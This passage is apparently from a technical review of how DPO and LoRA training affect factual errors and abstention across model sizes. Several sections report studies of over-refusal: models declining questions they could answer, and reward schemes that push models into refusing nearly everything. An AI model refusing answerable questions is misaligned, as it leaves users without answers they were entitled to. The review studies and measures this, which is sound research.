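Aouad and colleagues' formula suggests which facts training can improve. The limit is proportional to $\sigma$, the spread in quality among the available answers. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $k$, the standard deviation of its score is $\sqrt{k(1-k)}$, which is highest when $k$ is one half and zero when the model is always right or always wrong. The formula assumes a normal distribution, so it does not apply exactly to right-or-wrong answers. The reasoning still applies, because training that favours some of a model's answers over others can't favour a correct answer that the model never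 gives. The toy model of the gain also assumes this, since its new correct answers come only from questions that the language model already gets right in some samples.

Hou and colleagues found that gains shrank as models grew, but this may not hold for factual recall. A model can often work out the answer to a maths problem in steps, and training can make it do so more reliably, but it can't work out a person's date of birth. Results based on gold rewards and win rates are even harder to apply to facts because these measure overall quality, so a clear, complete answer with one wrong date can still beat a vague answer with no errors.

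A test of factuality-labelled DPO across model sizes could use Rafailov and colleagues' design, varying $\beta$, model size and training time. Researchers could then compare the models both at the same KL divergence and at each model's best checkpoint.

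## Comparisons of low-rank and full fine-tuning

Much of the direct evidence on DPO and factual errors comes from models trained with LoRA. In those experiments, the adapter also differs between models, so it could partly explain differences that appear to come from model size.

### The same rank at different widths

A square weight matrix of width $d$ has $d^2$ weights, and the two matrices of a rank-$r$ adapter have $2rd$ between them. The trainable share is therefore

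$$\frac{2rd}{d^2} = \frac{2r}{d}$$

The share halves each time the width $d$ doubles, unless the rank doubles too. The table applies this to the widths of the Qwen2.5 models.

| Qwen2.5 | Width | Adapter weights per square matrix, rank 16 | Trainable share, rank 16 | Rank needed for a 3.6% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 896 | 28,672 | 3.6% | 16 |
| 1.5B | 1,536 | 49,152 | 2.1% | 27 |
| 3B | 2,048 | 65,536 | 1.6% | 37 |
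| 7B | 3,584 | 114,688 | 0.9% | 64 |
| 14B | 5,120 | 163,840 | 0.6% | 91 |
| 72B | 8,192 | 262,144 | 0.4% | 146 |

*TrueBrief* and Canale both used rank 16 at every model size, so neither gave all its models the same treatment. It is not obvious which models this favours. The 72B model has nine times as many adapter weights per matrix as the 0.5B model, which helps if the adapter needs more capacity. But those weights are a ninth as large a share of the matrix's weights, which could hurt if training has to change much of what the matrix does.

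*TrueBrief* provides weak evidence on whether the share of parameters trained affects DPO's gains. That share fell by a factor of four from the 0.5B model to the 7B model, yet DPO removed roughly the same proportion of errors at both sizes. Either the share made little difference, or another effect of model size offset it.

### DPO and LoRA on a 124M model

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) compares low-rank and full fine-tuning directly by training the same model, GPT-2 (124M parameters), both ways. The main task was to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, with 283,011 training examples. For DPO, the correct label was the preferred answer and the incorrect label was the rejected one.

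| Accuracy | After SFT | After SFT and DPO | Gain from DPO | Relative error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89.87% | 90.05% | 0.18 points | 2% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 87.70% | 88.48% | 0.78 points | 6% |

Full fine-tuning scored about 2 points higher than LoRA, while DPO added less than 1 point to either. With a development set of 40,430 question pairs, DPO's gain is within the margin of error under full fine-tuning but not under LoRA. However, each result comes from a single run, and Feng and Yang chose the best checkpoints on the same questions.

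DPO's larger gain under LoRA may only mean that SFT had left more errors for further training to correct. This could also distort comparisons across model sizes. If SFT with a fixed adapter undertrains one model more than another, DPO will appear to help the more undertrained model more.

The small gain from DPO is also unsurprising for this task. The loss Feng and Yang give leaves out the reference model, so with only two possible labels it is nearly the same as the supervised loss, as in Canale's two-option questions. DPO without SFT reached 89.46%, close to the result for SFT alone.

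Several choices may have put LoRA at a disadvantage. Szep and colleagues found that LoRA usually keeps up with full fine-tuning on datasets of fewer than 100,000 examples, and this dataset was well above that size. In the main comparison of ranks, the LoRA learning rate was only four times the full fine-tuning rate, and other experiments suggest that it should be about ten times that rate. After three passes through the data, accuracy was 85.7% at rank 4, 86.3% at rank 8 and 85.2% at rank 16. Feng and Yang suggest that the larger adapter had too few updates to use its extra weights. But they also kept $\alpha$ at 16, so the factor $\alpha/r$ that scales the correction fell from 4 to 1 as the rank rose, which alone could have slowed the rank-16 adapter.

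The second task was to continue Shakespeare's sonnets. Feng and Yang scored the continuations by their overlap with the original text. DPO raised the score by at most 0.28 points, about as much as the score varied between random samples from one model. With 325 preference pairs built from only 65 sonnets, DPO never improved on its starting point. The results show that full fine-tuning can beat LoRA in a small model, but they do not show that it corrects more factual errors, because neither task tests factual knowledge.

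### When LoRA keeps up

*LoRA Without Regret*, published by John Schulman and colleagues in September 2025 on Thinking Machines' company blog, *Connectionism*, is more favourable to LoRA. It claims that LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about two thirds of the computation. According to one reader's notes on the post, LoRA does well when the dataset is small enough that the adapter's limited capacity doesn't matter, and it should be applied to the feedforward layers as well as attention. According to the same notes, large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, whatever its rank.

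mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, a public code repository, repeats the experiments on Qwen3-4B. LoRA again matched full fine-tuning when there was little data, in both SFT and reinforcement learning.

Preference data should rarely exhaust an adapter's capacity. Each label records only which of two answers is better, which is at most one bit of information, so the labels on Chaduvula and colleagues' 45,000 pairs contain at most 45,000 bits. A rank-16 adapter on the attention layers of Qwen2.5-7B has about 10 million trainable weights. The answers contain far more information than the labels, so capacity could still matter if training lasted long enough for the model to memorise the answers.

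Experiments with different ranks support this. In *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B on school maths problems with standard DPO. The trained model solved 63.5% of test problems with a rank-4 adapter, 64.4% with rank 16 and 63.8% with rank 64, a range of less than one percentage point.

Their own method compares the preferred and rejected answers piece by piece instead of as a whole, which gives the model more feedback from each pair. With this method, accuracy rose from 65.8% at rank 4 to 68.1% at rank 16 and 68.2% at rank 64. The rank a model needs may therefore depend on how much information the loss extracts from each pair. Mask-DPO, which uses a label for every sentence, might need a higher rank than standard DPO for the same reason.

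Oi and colleagues also report results for full fine-tuning of the 8B model. With standard DPO, the scores on both maths benchmarks match the LoRA scores to two decimal places, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. With three other preference methods, full fine-tuning scored 0.4 to 1.7 points lower than LoRA on the school maths problems. Full fine-tuning therefore had no visible advantage, although maths is a poor guide to factual recall.

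They also trained Llama-3-70B. Their method's advantage over standard DPO shrank from 3.7 points at 8B to 1.1 points at 70B, but the method removed a similar share of the errors left after standard DPO, 10% at 8B and 9% at 70B. As with the summaries in *TrueBrief*, the larger model's lower error rate accounts for most of the apparent decline.

### Learning rates

The learning rate can matter more than the rank, and a learning rate that works well for full fine-tuning is usually too low for LoRA. mlsquare found that the best learning rate for LoRA was around ten times higher, and that lower ranks needed lower learning rates in SFT. The notes on the original post give the same factor of ten but describe it as independent of rank.

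Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) tested the factor directly for DPO in *BA-DPO*, a study of how models absorb annotators' biases. They signed the answers in a preference dataset with names and simulated annotators who tended to favour names usually given to women. Before DPO, Qwen2.5-0.5B gave such names a total probability of 0.50 when it signed an answer.

| Training of the 0.5B model | Learning rate | Probability of a woman's name after DPO | Change in log-odds |
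|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.964 | 3.3 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.952 | 3.0 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 20 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.996 | 5.5 |

At ten times the learning rate, LoRA had nearly the same effect as full fine-tuning, but at forty times it overshot. The bias correction removed 93% of the shift at the middle rate but only 72% at the highest, because the model learned the bias faster than the correction could adjust. The calibration used one run per setting and measured a habit of style, not factual accuracy.

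Ferrara and colleagues then used the tenfold rate for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B without checking it against full fine-tuning at those sizes. With the same $\beta$, number of steps and batch size, DPO moved the models different distances from their reference models, with a KL divergence per token of 0.038 in the fully fine-tuned 0.5B model, 0.031 in Mistral-7B and 0.021 in Llama-3.1-8B. These models come from three families, so size may not be the cause. But if a factuality experiment had used the same settings, the 8B model's gain would have come from a much smaller change in behaviour than the 0.5B model's.

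In theory, the same learning rate should also act differently at different widths. Most of these experiments use a version of the optimiser Adam, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of its gradient. Each output of the adapter's matrix $A$ is a sum over all $d$ inputs. If all the weights in that sum move in a helpful direction, the output changes in proportion to $d$, or up to nine times as much at a width of 8,192 as at 896. In practice, some weights don't move in a helpful direction, so the difference will usually be smaller. It could still explain part of Canale's finding that larger models needed fewer examples, since every size had the same learning rate.

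In the F-DPO experiments, Chaduvula and colleagues trained their adapters at a learning rate of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, which is within the range that the Allen Institute used for full fine-tuning of OLMo 2. If the tenfold higher rate for LoRA also suits the seven models in the F-DPO experiments, the adapters may have learned too slowly. Some of the differences between the models could then reflect how much each had learned by the end of training.

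### Which layers the adapter covers

Two adapters with the same number of trainable weights can learn at different speeds. Chen, Dong and Zhang (2026), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, trained models on 10,000 general preference pairs with adapters on the attention layers. They put rank-16 adapters on only the middle third of the layers in one version, and spread the same number of weights across all the layers at rank 5 or 6 in another. They measured the DPO loss on held-out pairs, which starts at 0.693 because the model is initially identical to its reference.

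| Adapter | Trainable weights, Qwen2.5-7B | Fall in loss, Qwen2.5-7B | Trainable weights, Llama-3.1-8B | Fall in loss, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle third, rank 16 | 3.2 million | 0.016 | 4.7 million | 0.030 |
| All layers, rank 5 or 6 | 3.2 million | 0.008 | 4.7 million | 0.025 |
| All layers, rank 16 | 10.1 million | 0.019 | 13.6 million | 0.039 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, concentrating the adapter in the middle layers doubled the fall in loss. The effect of leaving out the other layers varied with model size. In Qwen2.5-3B, adapting only the middle third of layers did clearly worse than adapting all of them at rank 16, but at 14B the researchers could not detect a difference. A sweep that adapted only some layers could therefore worsen results more at one size than another.

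A lower loss did not reliably produce better answers, so loss can mislead as a measure of the gain at each model size. On Llama-3.1-8B, two model judges preferred the spread-out adapter's answers to the middle-third adapter's, even though the spread-out adapter had a higher loss. In an earlier experiment on Qwen3-8B, DPO lowered the loss from 0.693 to 0.679, but one judge's rating of overall quality fell from 3.31 to 3.26 out of 5, and two other judges found no reliable difference.

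Chen and colleagues also ran TruthfulQA on Qwen2.5-7B, using an earlier version of their software that did not always split prompts and answers at the right place. MC1 accuracy was 31.0% before DPO and between 31.3% and 31.6% after it, depending on which layers they trained. The largest change was five questions out of 817, and the intervals for the changes all included zero. MC2 scores fell by at most 0.1 points.

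DPO raised MC2 by 4 to 12 points in the Allen Institute's fully fine-tuned models, but the difference from Chen and colleagues' results can't all be attributed to the adapter. The institute used far more data, and its preference labels gave some weight to truthfulness. Chen and colleagues also trained very lightly. The final loss of 0.674 in their later experiment on Qwen2.5-7B corresponds to a pair weight of about 0.49, barely below the starting weight of 0.5, so the model had hardly begun to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones.

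Their results give one reason to doubt that a small trainable share limits the gains of large models. With rank-16 adapters on all layers, a judge's rating of overall quality rose by 0.21 points at 3B and 0.43 at 14B, even though the trainable share of a square weight matrix fell from 1.6% to 0.6%. The rating covers helpfulness, style and safety as well as accuracy, so factual gains may not follow the same pattern.

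### Effects on stored knowledge and on detecting errors

Preference training can damage a model's existing knowledge of facts, and LoRA may limit the damage. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, using about 100,000 pairs of prompts and answers in one set of experiments and about 20 billion tokens of raw text in another. LoRA learned less of the new material but also lost less of what the model could do before.

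If this holds for factual knowledge, LoRA may slow a small model's learning of unfamiliar facts, and so delay the rise in hallucinations that Gekhman and colleagues saw when their model learned such facts. In that case, LoRA results may also understate the harm that the same preference pairs would do to a small model under full fine-tuning.

LoRA does not always prevent forgetting, however. Canale's 0.5B models often lost more than 2 points on MMLU even though they were trained with LoRA. Because the rank was the same for every model size, the 0.5B models had the largest share of trainable parameters, which may have left them the least protected. Unfamiliar training questions or too high a learning rate could also explain the loss. Retraining the 0.5B model at rank 2 would help separate these causes, because it would then have about the same share of trainable parameters as the 72B model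 at rank 16.

The most relevant comparison for factual recall uses SFT instead of DPO. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B on three question-answering datasets. On TriviaQA and NQ-Open, where the models had to answer from memory, LoRA and two variants raised accuracy by 0.4 to 6.1 points. On SQuAD, where the answer is in a supplied passage, they raised it by at most 1.6 points. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, full fine-tuning came within 0.4 points of the best low-rank method. The researchers tried only one full fine-tuning recipe, so better tuning might have widened the gap.

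Training had a larger effect on how easily software could detect wrong answers. One detector samples ten answers to a question and checks how many agree with the main one. For Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, the chance that this detector rated a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one rose from 80% to 90% after LoRA training. Detectors based on agreement or on the probability of the whole answer usually improved. They also improved after full fine-tuning, so the low-rank adapter was not the cause. Detectors based on uncertainty about individual words gave mixed results.

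After low-rank training, a classifier trained on the models' internal activations to predict whether an answer was right did better on TriviaQA but worse on NQ-Open. The improvement in the other detectors therefore does not mean that the models' internal signals of correctness got better. Hu and colleagues link that improvement to more uniform answers, which make real disagreement easier to notice. Asking the untrained Llama model for short answers did not reproduce the gains on TriviaQA or NQ-Open, although it improved most detectors on SQuAD.

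A test that relies on such a detector could therefore show a change in hallucinations when training had mainly changed the answer format. Preference training may also have a different effect from SFT. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF makes models overconfident, which would make wrong answers harder to detect.

### Controls for a size sweep with LoRA

Adapters probably do not explain every apparent effect of size. The Allen Institute's larger models gained more on TruthfulQA after full fine-tuning, as did OpenAI's larger models after RLHF, so this trend does not depend on LoRA. Adapters are a more serious concern in Canale's comparison of learning speeds and in the F-DPO experiments, neither of which included full fine-tuning.

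A fair comparison across model sizes would train each model at least twice, once at a fixed rank and once at a rank proportional to its width. For Qwen2.5, the second series could use rank 16 at 0.5B, 64 at 7B and 146 at 72B. If larger models gained more in both series, the share of parameters trained would not explain the trend. The adapters should cover every linear layer, and $\alpha$ should rise with the rank to keep the low-rank update at the same scale.

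The learning rate needs separate tuning at each model size, with the same number of trials and a validation set kept separate from the final test data. Comparing the models at equal KL divergence would control for any remaining difference in how far each adapter had moved its model.

Full fine-tuning of the smaller models would show whether the gap between the two methods depends on size. This takes little compute at 0.5B. Ferrara and colleagues needed 70 to 150 minutes on one graphics card for each full fine-tuning run at that size, compared with seven to nine hours for a LoRA run at 8B. If full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 3 points at 0.5B but only matched it at 7B, a sweep that used only LoRA would overstate how much more the larger model gains.

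The researchers should test each model on facts it answered correctly before training, about subjects that do not appear in the preference pairs. A general knowledge score can stay level while a model gains some facts and loses others. Tracking the same questions at every size would show whether a small model's gain is low because it learned little or because it forgot as much as it learned.

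## Studies that separate wrong answers from refusals to answer

F-DPO's hallucination rates do not show whether the 1B model learned to answer more questions correctly or to refuse more of them. Other researchers have counted correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, mostly after SFT or reinforcement learning and less often after DPO. At every model size in their experiments, wrong answers fell mostly because the models refused more questions. Larger models refuse fewer questions they could have answered, but the evidence that they gain more correct answers is weak.

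### Two models with the same fall in hallucinations

In this invented example, two models each start with 50 correct answers, 40 wrong answers and 10 refusals per hundred questions. Training lowers both to 25 wrong answers. Model A now answers the other 15 questions correctly, while model B refuses to answer them. The table scores both models under Kalai and colleagues' penalty rule, which deducts $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer at a confidence threshold of $t$.

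| Rule | Deduction per wrong answer | Both models before | Model A after | Model B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0 | 50 | 65 | 50 |
| $t$ = 50% | 1 | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| $t$ = 75% | 3 | −70 | −10 | −25 |
| $t$ = 90% | 9 | −310 | −160 | −175 |

Replacing a wrong answer with a right one gains $1/(1-t)$ points, and replacing it with a refusal gains $t/(1-t)$, which is $t$ times as much. If only accuracy counts, model B has gained nothing, but at a threshold of 90% it has gained nine tenths as much as model A.

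Refusals can also replace correct answers. If model B had declined five more questions that it used to get right, it would have lost 5 points under every rule. That loss is a third of its gain at a threshold of 50% and less than 4% of its gain at 90%.

### TruthRL in models from 3B to 70B

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the 50% rule as a training reward, giving +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. It trained with GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If $C$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct and $W$ are wrong, the average reward is $(C-W)/G$. An abstention earns 0, which is above the average whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones.

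Wei and colleagues trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions with up to 50 web pages each. They report the hallucination rate and a truthfulness score, which is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. The shares below are calculated from these two figures, as percentages of all CRAG questions.

| Model | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Declined, before → after | Relative fall in wrong answers |
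|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.1 → 38.1 | 45.4 → 16.2 | 9.5 → 45.7 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.0 → 50.4 | 38.4 → 17.3 | 12.6 → 32.3 | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 56.2 → 58.2 | 27.1 → 18.2 | 16.7 → 23.6 | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.0 → 48.9 | 45.1 → 21.5 | 7.9 → 29.6 | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.8 → 56.6 | 43.5 → 19.4 | 7.7 → 24.0 | 55% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.5 → 57.9 | 26.4 → 17.3 | 15.1 → 24.8 | 34% |

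Wrong answers fell by 21 to 29 points in the four smaller models and by 9 in the two largest. The proportional drop was also larger in the smaller models. In Qwen2.5, the change in correct answers improved with size, from −7.0 points at 3B to +1.4 at 7B and +2.0 at 32B. The Llama models, which come from three different releases, do not follow this pattern. The 8B model gained 7.8 points and the 70B model lost 0.6.

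Which Qwen model improved most depends on the penalty for wrong answers. On accuracy alone, the 32B model improved most. At a threshold of 50%, the 3B model gained 22.2 points and the 32B model gained 10.9. The 3B model's gain overtakes the 32B model's at a threshold of about 31%.

Wei and colleagues found that training increased correct answers only when the models had documents to read. On average over four benchmarks, including CRAG, Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4% with documents but fell from 32.1% to 31.0% without them. Without documents, its wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5% because refusals rose from 14.8% to 48.5%. This fits the theory that training cannot supply facts a model never stored. They tested models without documents only at 7B and 8B, so their results don't show how the effect on recall varies with model size.

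R-Tuning, one of the baselines for TruthRL, resembles the invented example. It is a form of SFT that trains the model to say "I don't know" to questions it cannot answer. Without documents, Qwen2.5-7B answered 11.3% of questions wrongly after R-Tuning, close to the 12.9% after TruthRL. But it answered only 9.8% correctly after R-Tuning, compared with 18.6% after TruthRL.

### DPO as a way to teach abstention

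Wei and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO. They sampled 256 answers to each question. If none was right, they marked "I don't know" as preferred over a wrong answer. Otherwise, they marked a right answer as preferred over a wrong one. In iterative DPO, they built new pairs from the latest model's answers and trained again. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks in the setting with documents.

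| Llama-3.1-8B | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| DPO | 41.0% | 51.1% | 7.9% |
| Iterative DPO, third round | 44.3% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 40.8% | 42.8% | 16.4% |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

One round of DPO slightly increased correct answers but did not increase refusals, possibly because of how the researchers built the pairs. If the model got a question right once in 256 attempts, the pair for that question trained it to answer, whereas TruthRL's reward would usually favour abstaining. By the third round, iterative DPO gave as many correct answers as TruthRL, so TruthRL's remaining advantage came entirely from refusals. The fourth round undid much of the progress.

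DPO pairs can also discourage refusals. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, included pairs that ranked a correct answer above "I don't know" on questions the model could answer. They first used SFT to teach Llama 2 7B to decline TriviaQA questions it could not answer. SFT alone produced 28.6% correct answers and 46.2% justified refusals. A model trained by SFT on half the data and then DPO on the other half produced 39.3% correct answers and 38.6% justified refusals.

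DPO recovered many correct answers but lost some justified refusals. The combined share of correct answers and justified refusals rose from 74.8% to 77.9%. On Natural Questions, a harder set that the researchers did not train on, it fell from 69.9% to 66.5%. Both DPO experiments used a single model size, so they do not show whether DPO's effect on the mix of answers and refusals depends on model size.

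### Why weaker models refuse more

If abstaining earns a reward of $r$ and a wrong answer earns −1, answering with confidence $p$ has an expected reward of $2p-1$. Answering pays only when

$$p > \frac{1+r}{2}$$

A model that is usually below this threshold gets the most reward by refusing to answer nearly everything. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied $r$ while training two small models with LoRA on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams.

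| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Granite-3.3-2B: correct / wrong / declined | Qwen3-4B: correct / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

With TruthRL's reward of 0 for declining, the 2B model declined 78% of the questions and the 4B model 16%. Jha and colleagues take the 4B model's higher accuracy as a sign of better internal calibration. Accuracy before training is a simpler explanation. The 2B model was right on 48% of the questions it attempted, just below the 50% threshold above which answering earns more than declining, and the 4B model was right on 71%. The models also belong to different families, and the test had only about 100 questions.

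The effect of training also depends on how often the model declines to answer beforehand. On open-ended maths problems, the 2B model almost never declined before training, so GRPO had hardly any abstentions to reinforce. With a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, the model still never declined after training, and its correct answers rose from 46% to 66%. Similar training of the same model can therefore produce mainly refusals on one task and mainly correct answers on another.

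*KARL* (2026) calls the extreme case an "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so fixed rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer push the model towards refusing before its accuracy can improve. Small models should fall into this trap more often because they produce more such groups. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained agents that search for information, and even a reward of 0.05 for refusing led them to refuse 99.9% of questions when reinforcement learning started without prior SFT.

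Grading mistakes can have the same effect. When Wei and colleagues replaced their model judge with a simple rule-based one, Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer 96% of CRAG questions and got none right. A rule that rejects correct answers because of their wording would make abstaining look better than it is.

Newer methods adjust the reward to avoid this problem. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) varied the reward for abstaining on each question according to the group of answers the model gave. This handled abstention better than a fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets, without lowering accuracy.

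*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used a binary reward with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Before this training, Qwen3-8B rarely declined to answer. Afterwards, its accuracy on the PopQA questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, while its accuracy over all questions fell by less than 15% in relative terms. These figures imply that it declined to answer about half the questions. As in TruthRL's tests without documents, refusals account for the whole fall in wrong answers.

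### Refusing questions the model could answer

Cheng and colleagues repeated their SFT experiment on the chat versions of Llama 2 at three sizes. They sampled ten answers to each question from each model and counted the question as known only if all ten were right. They used a refusal as the training answer for the remaining questions, so each model had its own training labels.

| Llama 2 after SFT | 7B | 13B | 70B |
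|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 28.6% | 33.9% | 57.8% |
| Declined, unknown question | 46.2% | 41.4% | 22.7% |
| Declined, known question | 19.2% | 17.5% | 10.8% |
| Wrong | 6.0% | 7.2% | 8.7% |

The 70B model answered twice as many questions correctly as the 7B model, but it looks worst when judged only by hallucination rate. It gave more wrong answers because it attempted twice as many questions.

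As model size increased, unnecessary refusals fell from 40% of the combined total of correct answers and unnecessary refusals at 7B to 34% at 13B and 16% at 70B. The 70B model declined less often, but its refusals were no better targeted, since the share of refusals that were unnecessary was about the same at each size (29%, 30% and 32%).

The researchers also chose the 70B checkpoint differently. For the smaller models, they kept the checkpoint that did best on a validation set. At 70B, that checkpoint refused many known questions, so they used the last one. This choice may explain part of the fall in unnecessary refusals at 70B.

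Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, used a looser definition, counting a question as known if at least one in ten of the model's answers was right. They balanced each model's training data between questions it answered correctly and questions it answered incorrectly. They measured over-refusal as the share of previously correct answers that became refusals. Their prudence score is the share of refusals among questions the model did not answer correctly before or after training. The results below are for TriviaQA and the method of theirs that best preserved accuracy, which also taught the model to state its confidence in words.

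| Llama 2 | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal, prompt only | 36.6% | 12.5% | 4.9% |
| Over-refusal, after SFT | 11.4% | 10.7% | 6.5% |
| Prudence, prompt only | 62.1% | 33.8% | 18.3% |
| Prudence, after SFT | 56.0% | 58.9% | 51.4% |

Yang and colleagues concluded that larger models learn more from examples of refusals. Compared with a prompt that permits "I don't know", SFT changed prudence scores by −6, +25 and +33 points, from the smallest model to the largest. However, the final scores did not rise with model size, because the prompt alone had made the 7B model refuse so readily. A clearer result is that the 70B model over-refused less after training, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

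Both studies used the model's answers before training to decide which questions it knew. The model may have lost some of those facts since, in which case refusing is justified. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) avoids this problem by asking each declined question again with a prompt that requires an answer. If that answer is right, the refusal was probably unnecessary, though the model may have guessed. Running this test before and after DPO would distinguish refusals caused by lost knowledge from those caused by added caution.

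### Questions that no model could answer

Some questions can't be answered whatever facts a model has stored, such as how much medicine to give a dog whose weight isn't stated. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. From Llama 3.1 8B to 405B, size had almost no effect on how often the models abstained when they should have. *Abstain-R1* (2026) likewise concludes that neither scale nor standard post-training automatically makes models abstain reliably on unanswerable questions.

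Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3 after each stage of training. SFT and DPO increased appropriate abstention for most kinds of question, except those that lacked necessary details. Reinforcement learning on maths and precise instructions then reduced appropriate abstention. The results were similar at 8B and 70B. A fall in PopQA accuracy after DPO, such as the 2.3-point drop in Tülu 3 70B, may therefore be partly due to more refusals rather than lost knowledge.

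The benchmark tests whether a model notices missing information, such as a dog's weight, which a small model can do as easily as a large one. It does not measure whether a model can tell if it knows a fact, such as an obscure date.

### Confidence after preference training

To decide when to abstain, a model needs some signal of how likely it is to be right. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue that DPO and reinforcement learning distort this signal. Unlike DPO, SFT trains a model to match the frequencies in its training data.

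Suppose a model gives one of two possible answers a probability of 60%, and annotators also prefer that answer 60% of the time. SFT on their choices would leave the probability at 60%. The DPO loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta m)$ equals 0.6. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that requires an $m$ of 4.05, which multiplies the odds of the answer by 58 and raises its probability to 99%. This result doesn't depend on the model's size, although size may affect how close training gets to 99%.

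Xie and colleagues tested the argument by training Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data. SFT reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.3 to 3.4 points, while DPO and GRPO made confidence less reliable. They tested only one model size. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also reports overconfidence in models trained on preference data, including the DPO version of OLMo 2 7B, and adds a calibration term to the training loss to reduce it.

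A model can become more confident and still get better at declining to answer when it should. TruthRL raised Llama-3.1-8B's already high confidence but lowered the share of wrong answers at each level of confidence. The probabilities a model assigns to its words can therefore be a poor guide to whether it has learned when to decline.

To compare sizes, Xie and colleagues asked finished chat models whether their own answers were correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the confidence in each answer. The table gives their results for TriviaQA without source texts. The last column shows the chance that a random correct answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, so guessing would give 50%.

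| Model | Error rate | Gap between confidence and accuracy | Correct answer ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.8% | 25.5 points | 82.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.0% | 18.1 points | 85.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.6% | 41.1 points | 77.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 28.0% | 23.1 points | 81.4% |

The larger models have a smaller gap, but much of the difference comes from their higher accuracy. A model that was certain of every answer would have a gap equal to its error rate. As a share of the error rate, the gap fell slightly in Gemma, from 88% to 83%, and rose in Qwen, from 56% to 67%.

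The last column is less affected by overall accuracy, and it improved by only 3 to 4 points in each family. Averaged over all seven of the researchers' tasks, it rose by 3.7 points in Gemma and 0.4 in Qwen. Larger models therefore seem somewhat better at recognising their own mistakes on trivia questions, but their advantage in answering correctly is much larger.
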